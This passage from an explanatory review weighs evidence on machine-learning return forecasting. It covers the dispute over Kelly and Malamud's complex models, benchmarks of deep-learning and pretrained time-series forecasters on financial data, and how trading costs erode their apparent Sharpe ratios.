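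In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of slides from Seoul National University, summarises their answers to Nagel. According to the slides, the forecasting power disappeared when Kelly and Malamud used fake predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but unrelated to returns. They consider it unsurprising that a model misses a pattern when researchers change only the returns. They also describe Nagel's rule as a distillation, or simple summary, of what the complex model found.

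Nagel objects that the fake predictors had constant volatility, so using them removed the volatility timing along with the information. His own predictors keep the volatility but may also keep some information, because volatility might help to predict returns. The reversal experiment suggests that the model adopts momentum whether or not the data support it, which makes the distillation argument less convincing.

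A planted-signal test would separate the two explanations more cleanly. The researcher would keep the predictors unchanged and add to returns a component that depends on one fast-moving predictor, with a positive sign in one version and a negative sign in another. A model that learns should profit from the added component in both versions, while recency weighting should not, because an average of recent returns barely predicts the next value of a fast-moving predictor. Gradually weakening the planted signal would also show how strong a pattern must be for 12 months of data to be enough. Nagel's reversal experiment comes closest to this test, since last month's return is one of the predictors.

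### The missing intercept

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, trace the profits to an even simpler source. Kelly and colleagues fitted their regressions without an intercept, the constant term that lets a model forecast the average return regardless of the predictors. Many of the random features have averages well away from zero, so they can stand in for the missing constant. Guo and colleagues added an unpenalised intercept and centred the features. With these changes, increasing the penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero and moves the forecast towards the average return over the training window.

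They prove that if the predictors have no relationship with returns, the best penalty is infinitely large. On market data with 12-month windows, their results are close to this case:

| | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Sharpe ratio, trading on the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Sharpe ratio, random features with a penalty of 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
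| t-statistic of the random features' extra return over the market | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| The same, over the market and the 12-month average | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The 12-month average was a useful timing signal before 1975 but not afterwards, and the complex model's performance followed the same pattern. Its R² against the 12-month average was about zero in both periods. In a further test, the model received blocks of features from randomly chosen other dates. Its Sharpe ratio with the real features was only at the 33rd percentile of the results from these mismatched blocks, so having the right predictors for each date did not help.

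If Kelly and colleagues measured their R² of 0.6% against a forecast of zero, as their theory does, then always forecasting the average return would have scored higher. Over 1931–2020, the market had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.51, so its average monthly return was about 0.15 standard deviations. A constant forecast of that size would have had an R² of about 2%, although nobody could have known the right constant in advance.

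Guo and colleagues also used the data to select the penalty, and their procedure selected the largest one available in 48% of months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the procedure judged each penalty by its error in a single month, which makes the selection close to random. The largest penalty usually wins whenever the return falls on the opposite side of the average from the model's forecast, which happens almost half the time when the signal is weak. The insignificant results after 1975 do not prove that no signal exists either, since a strategy with a true information ratio of 0.2 would have an expected t-statistic of only about 1.4 over 46 years. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) starts from this distinction between the signal a model can learn and the signal that exists, and uses random features to estimate a lower bound on true predictability.

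Nagel lists several other criticisms. Jonathan Berk objected that no investor could earn the published Sharpe ratios because they are averages over 1,000 random draws. Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts across draws before computing performance, and the advantage of larger models disappeared. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small random models is in effect a large model. Álvaro Cartea and two colleagues showed that errors in measuring the predictors limit the benefit of complexity. The reply, according to the Seoul slides, is that enough added noise will break any model.

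### What shrinkage can and cannot do with noise

The dispute directly tests the argument about noisy feedback, because a 12-month window of market returns is about as noisy as training data can be. In the earlier example, one predictor with a coefficient of 0.07 explains about 0.5% of the variation in returns. For this example, the table gives the approximate expected R² against a forecast of zero, for least squares and for the best amount of shrinkage.

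| Independent observations | 12 | 60 | 120 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −8% | −1.2% | −0.3% | 0.4% |
| Best shrinkage | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.39% |

With 12 observations, shrinkage removes almost all the damage, but the forecaster gains only about a twentieth of what is predictable. Choosing the right amount of shrinkage also requires knowing roughly how strong the signal is. With 800 observations, shrinkage hardly matters. Noise therefore does not always ruin large models. A suitably penalised model with 12,000 coefficients can be almost harmless, because its forecasts barely respond to the predictors.

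Nagel makes a similar calculation for many features. Twelve observations can reveal at most 12 directions in a space of 12,000 features, so a model cannot learn most of a truly complex pattern from them. If all 12,000 features matter equally and are independent, the attainable annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.02 with realistic noise and 0.10 with no noise. The actual strategy had an information ratio of about 0.3. The independence assumption is extreme, because the real features all come from 15 predictors and overlap heavily. But Nagel points out that slow-moving predictors make learning harder, since they take few distinct values in a year. He expects complex models to do better with long samples and many stocks.

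Longer windows make non-stationarity a problem again. Kelly and colleagues' theory assumes that the relationship stays fixed as the number of observations grows without limit. Capponi and colleagues, whose error bound includes a term for drift, quote Kelly and Malamud's concession that "likely non-stationarities in financial markets data" call for further work on models that can withstand structural breaks. The weak results after 1975 illustrate the problem. Nagel found that almost all the gains of both the complex strategy and the simple momentum rule came before the 1970s. A model that weights recent returns by construction cannot detect that momentum has stopped working, and its owner would also be slow to find out, because it takes about 44 years of returns to distinguish an information ratio of 0.3 from zero.

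## How learned forecasters perform on financial data

A single market's monthly returns are about the hardest data to train a forecaster on. Other tests use financial data with more to learn from, such as thousands of shares, many futures contracts, and spreads that jump on known dates. These tests help separate failures caused by noise, change over time, and training on the wrong kind of data.

### Returns and funding spreads under the same rules

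Tests on financial data are hard to compare because each team cleans its data differently. Jeremiah Bejarano, of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, and six co-authors therefore built a common set of 25 datasets in *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026). Twelve contain returns on assets such as shares, bonds and currencies. Five contain basis spreads, which are gaps between prices that should be nearly equal, such as a Treasury bond's price and the price implied by its futures. These gaps widen when funding is scarce. The other eight contain indicators for banks and other intermediaries. A dozen methods forecast each series using only its own past.

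The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) groups the methods into families. The table gives each family's median R² against the historical average.

| | Returns | Basis spreads | Bank and intermediary indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical statistical (3 methods) | −0.038 | 0.569 | 0.030 |
| Hybrid (2 methods) | −0.025 | 0.621 | 0.097 |
| Deep learning (6 methods) | −0.029 | 0.624 | 0.044 |

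On returns, no family beat the average of past values. The mean R² was −0.26 for deep learning and −0.35 for the hybrids, against −0.08 for the classical methods, so the flexible models forecast very badly on some datasets. Deep learning had a slightly lower median MASE (0.726) than the historical average (0.746). But forecasting the median outcome, rather than the mean, minimizes absolute error, so this gain does not show that the networks could predict average returns.

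The high R² on spreads comes partly from persistence. If a spread stays wide for weeks, any forecast that follows the latest value will beat the historical average. An AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.79 would have an R² of 0.62 one step ahead without any repeating pattern. A better measure of what the flexible models added is their lead over the classical methods, about 0.05 in median R². Their median MASE was also lower, 0.49 for deep learning against 0.69.

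The Office of Financial Research attributes this gain to recurring structure, such as funding pressure at the end of each quarter. This is plausible because quarter-end jumps are hard to trade away. But the benchmark does not isolate the effect of this structure, and a linear model with a quarter-end calendar might achieve much of the same gain. Five spread datasets are also a very small sample, and the methods did not do well on all of them. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* plots four methods' forecasts of the gap between Treasury bonds and their futures, and the forecasts differ widely from one another and from the actual values.

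### A rule learned from other kinds of series

Pretrained forecasters learn mostly from series that behave very differently from share returns. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025, revised November 2026) tested how well this training transfers. The data are daily returns above the risk-free rate in 94 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023, and the main test covered US shares from 2001 to 2023. Each model forecast a share's next daily return from its last 5, 21, 252 or 512 daily returns. The researchers used some pretrained models zero-shot and retrained all the other models every year on the data available by then.

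They also turned the forecasts into portfolios. Each day, a portfolio bought the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts and bet against the 10% with the lowest, with equal amounts in each share. The table shows annual Sharpe ratios before trading costs, and R² measured against a forecast of zero. CatBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, was the strongest conventional method overall.

| | R², 5 days | R², 512 days | Sharpe, 5 days | Sharpe, 512 days |
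|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% | 5.70 | 6.39 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −46.86% | −1.37% | −3.99 | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned on returns | −17.02% | −1.89% | −0.80 | −0.32 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on returns | −3.18% | −0.59% | −0.07 | 5.42 |

Noisy forecasts could explain the zero-shot model's R² of −46.86%, but not its Sharpe ratio of −3.99. Forecasts with no information would have a Sharpe ratio of about zero before trading costs, with a standard error of about 0.2 over 23 years. The model consistently picked the wrong shares, so it must have been applying a rule with the wrong sign. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that it extrapolated recent returns, whereas daily returns tend to reverse.

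Temperatures, sales and many other series in a general training collection are persistent, so a network that sees only five values will tend to expect the latest movement to last. Suppose it forecasts returns like an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5, while the true coefficient is −0.05. Its R² against a forecast of zero is then

$$(-0.05)^2-(0.5+0.05)^2\approx-30\%$$

and its positions lose money on average. More training data of the same general kind would not correct the mistake.

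A longer window helps because a model can use it to tell that the series is not persistent. From 512 returns, the model can estimate the coefficient to within about 0.04, which is enough to rule out a value of 0.5. Butera and colleagues describe this identification task. Zero-shot Chronos improved steadily as the window grew, but its Sharpe ratio at 512 days was still less than half of CatBoost's.

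Fine-tuning mostly removed the wrong rule but did not teach the model a useful one. Fine-tuned Chronos's best Sharpe ratio at any window was 0.07. Fine-tuning lowered TimesFM 2's R² at every window, including a drop from −28% to −530% at the five-day window. Rahimikia and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings, so other settings might do better.

The version of Chronos trained from scratch has about 46 million parameters, against 710 million for the pretrained one, yet its Sharpe ratio was 4.89 at 252 days and 5.42 at 512. The architecture could therefore learn from returns, and the pretrained version's earlier failure came largely from its training data. However, Toto, another general pretrained model, had a zero-shot Sharpe ratio of 6.10 at 512 days despite an R² of −111%, because its forecasts were far too large but ranked the shares well. General training can therefore produce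 a useful ranking, but a forecaster could not easily know in advance which such models would work.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FinCast*, also trained a model on financial data alone. It has a billion parameters and learned from more than 20 billion time points on shares, currencies, cryptocurrencies and futures. They report errors 20% lower on average than rival models in zero-shot tests and 23% lower in tests against models trained for the task. These results support training on data from the right field, but the comparisons were with other networks, so they do not show that the model can forecast better than simply repeating the last price.

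### Adding more financial series

Rahimikia and colleagues also enlarged the training data, first by adding returns from other countries, which raised the number of observations from 131 million to 445 million. They then added either monthly company characteristics, such as measures of profitability and debt, or an equal number of artificial series of the same length. The model treats each characteristic of each company as a separate series to forecast. The table gives Sharpe ratios on US shares with 512 days of input.

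| Training data | CatBoost | Chronos, 46 million parameters | TimesFM, 20 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US returns | 6.39 | 5.42 | 3.61 |
| Returns from all countries | 4.67 | 6.04 | 3.30 |
| All returns plus company characteristics | not tested | 6.13 | 7.62 |
| All returns plus artificial series | not tested | 6.72 | 7.07 |

Pooling returns across countries hurt CatBoost at every window, helped Chronos modestly at long windows, and hurt TimesFM. With the additional series, TimesFM overtook CatBoost. Its R² at 512 days rose from −14.8% to −1.3% with the characteristics and to −1.6% with the artificial series. The artificial series contain no information about companies, so most of the benefit cannot have come from learning more about finance. One likely explanation is that the additional series kept the network from fitting noise in returns and producing forecasts that were too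 large.

Company characteristics can also be inputs to the forecast itself. In 2020, Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu used them in networks trained on pooled data from all US shares. Their best network had an R² of about 0.4% on monthly returns, measured against a forecast of zero. Detecting a pattern that weak takes about 1,000 independent examples, which is more than 80 years of monthly returns for one share, but thousands of shares can supply them much sooner. The characteristics also give the network information about each share that a window of past returns may not contain. The methods in the Office of Financial Research benchmark had only past returns to work with, so the two results do not contradict each other.

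Researchers disagree about whether such networks should be trained on data pooled across countries. According to Rahimikia and colleagues, a 2023 study by Hellum, Pedersen and Rønn-Nielsen found that global models beat local ones at predicting returns from characteristics. But Darwin Choi, Wenxi Jiang and Chao Zhang reported in 2025 that market-specific networks beat global ones. Both results are possible if some relationships between characteristics and returns hold everywhere and others depend on a market's rules and investors.

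### What noise costs when the training data are right

Simulated data can entirely remove the mismatch between training and test data. *FinStressTS* contains 30 simulated settings built from six features of financial data: clustered volatility, volatility that persists over several horizons, heavy tails, switches between regimes, jumps that trigger more jumps, and long quiet stretches between bursts of activity. Each setting has 50 series of 2,000 steps, and the models forecast one step ahead. The score is the average absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the data.

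For normally distributed noise, always forecasting the mean gives an error of 0.798, and repeating the last value gives 1.128. In the basic setting with clustered volatility, the AR(1) had an error of 0.797 and repeating the last value gave 1.127, so there was almost nothing to learn about the next value. The Transformers had errors between 0.804 and 0.863, about 1% to 8% higher than the AR(1)'s, because they found patterns in noise. The AR(1) had the lowest error in 27 of the 30 settings, and another linear model had the lowest in the other three.

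In the settings with clustered volatility and heavy tails, the networks stopped improving after about 40% of the training set. With regime switching, they were still improving at the largest sample sizes. A longer history contains more switches, so a network can learn what the regimes look like and how long they last. This works only when regimes recur, because past data would not prepare a network for a regime that has never occurred.

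The M6 competition tested forecasts on live markets, so nobody could train on the test period. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes its 12 four-week rounds, which began in March 2022. For 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, teams estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the group. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, and only 23% of the teams beat it. Moving away from 20% without real information makes the expected score worse.

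Teams also submitted portfolios, and the best forecasters were not the best investors. The R² between the two rankings was only 0.099. This is weak evidence that accurate forecasts are useless for investing, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of results is about 1. The competition also allowed any method and any data, so its results show how hard the task is for everyone but don't compare networks with simpler models.

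### Architectures on futures

Model rankings from electricity and traffic data do not carry over well to markets. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on daily futures and currency data. The first training period was 1990–2010, and the test ran from 2010 to 2024. Each model produced a position between −1 (a full bet on a fall) and 1 (a full bet on a rise), and was trained to maximise the portfolio's Sharpe ratio rather than to minimise forecast error. Each model also received a label for the asset, so it did not have to identify the series from its input window.

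The table gives Sharpe ratios before trading costs. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps from earlier inputs. VLSTM adds a component that selects the relevant inputs on each date, and LPatchTST passes the inputs through an LSTM and then through PatchTST.

| | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.89 | 0.06 | 1.35 | 0.77 |
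| DLinear | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| iTransformer | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| PatchTST | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.07 | 0.75 |
| LPatchTST | 2.37 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| VLSTM | 2.70 | 2.61 | 1.88 | 2.40 |

PatchTST and iTransformer did no better than an autoregression. LPatchTST did three times as well as PatchTST on the same data, so a lack of signal does not explain PatchTST's weak result. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks do better because their gated memory filters out noise and adapts as conditions change. Differences among the best models were often not statistically significant, but differences between the best and weakest models usually were. Each result averages the positions from the ten best of 50 training runs, chosen on validation data. VLSTM's Sharpe ratio was 2.40 both with this method and with the five best of 25 runs.

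These results seem to conflict with the finding that returns are nearly unforecastable, but a portfolio can combine many very weak forecasts. If $K$ independent assets each have a daily forecast with a small R², the portfolio's annual Sharpe ratio is about

$$\sqrt{252\,K\,R^2}$$

With 50 independent assets, a Sharpe ratio of 2.40 requires an R² of only about 0.05% in each. Detecting such a pattern in one series would take roughly 35 years of daily data, and scoring each series separately would give an R² of about zero. Real futures are not independent, so the R² would have to be somewhat higher. The two measures also differed in a related way in the stock tests and in the dispute over very large models, where R² was negative but Sharpe ratios were positive.

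### Small companies and trading costs

The high Sharpe ratios on US shares come almost entirely from small companies. With 512 days of input, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was 12.69 for the smallest quarter of companies and 0.16 for the largest. Chronos trained from scratch had ratios of 10.99 and 0.82. Part of the apparent profit probably comes from recorded prices moving between dealers' buying and selling prices.

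Trading costs removed most of the remaining value. Rahimikia and colleagues charged each portfolio a daily cost on every position it held. At 0.20% a day, this comes to about 50% a year, more than CatBoost's gross return of 47%.

| Sharpe ratio with 512 days of input | No costs | Size-dependent costs | 0.20% a day | 0.40% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.39 | 0.16 | −0.47 | −7.32 |
| Chronos, trained on US returns | 5.42 | −1.34 | −2.00 | −9.42 |
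| TimesFM, trained with artificial series | 7.07 | 0.71 | 0.06 | −6.95 |

The size-dependent costs are about 0.11% a day for larger companies and 0.21% for smaller ones. Charging them daily overstates the cost of positions held for several days. But if the portfolio replaces a position every day, a 0.20% charge allows only 0.10% each for buying and selling, which is not extreme for shares in small companies. A rule that traded only when the expected gain exceeded the cost might keep more of the profit, but the study did not test one.

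In *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios*, Zhang, Cheng and Leung (2026) compared 15 models on US shares, using forecasts from March 2020 to December 2024 and accounting for the cost of actual trading. To rank the models, they resampled the data many times and drew random weights for seven criteria, including returns, turnover and the largest loss. No model came first in more than about 36% of these combinations. They then tested five models in a realistic portfolio with $100 million to invest and limits on trading volume and risk. At a cost of 0.20% per unit traded, all five had negative Sharpe ratios in the main version of this test. In broader portfolios without these limits, some forecasts remained profitable after costs.

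*Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* also attributes part of the lost profit to high turnover and extreme positions. It is less pessimistic about what the networks learn, finding that they identify mispriced shares in ways consistent with most known patterns.

Futures are much cheaper to trade, with typical costs of about 0.01% per trade according to Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues. But VLSTM has a reported turnover of about 967, compared with 483 for xLSTM, a newer recurrent network. If these figures are annual multiples of the capital invested, a cost of 0.01% would reduce VLSTM's annual return from 24.0% before costs to 14.3%, and xLSTM's from 17.9% to 13.1%. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues also report that the ranking of the leading models barely changes at costs up to 0.05%. This is hard to reconcile with the turnover, because a cost of 0.05% would take 48 points a year from VLSTM's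 return.

### Whether the patterns faded

Results on US shares weakened towards the end of the 2001–2023 test, which is the clearest sign of change over time in these studies. CatBoost, the linear models and the networks all declined, so the cause cannot be a weakness of one architecture. Rahimikia and colleagues link the decline to McLean and Pontiff's finding that predictors lose strength after publication.

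The models could also have declined because they were slow to adapt. The researchers retrained them every year on the whole history since 1990, so by 2023 much of the training data was decades old. If the pattern had changed rather than disappeared, training on only the latest five or ten years might have preserved more accuracy, but the study did not compare training windows. The choice could matter here because the best window varied over time in the industry-portfolio test by Capponi and colleagues.

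Evidence from other studies is mixed. VLSTM's Sharpe ratio on futures fell from 2.70 in 2010–2014 to 1.88 in 2020–2024, but LPatchTST's hardly changed and the AR(1)'s rose. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45, so VLSTM's decline could easily be chance. *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* found that deep-learning signals remained profitable in recent years.
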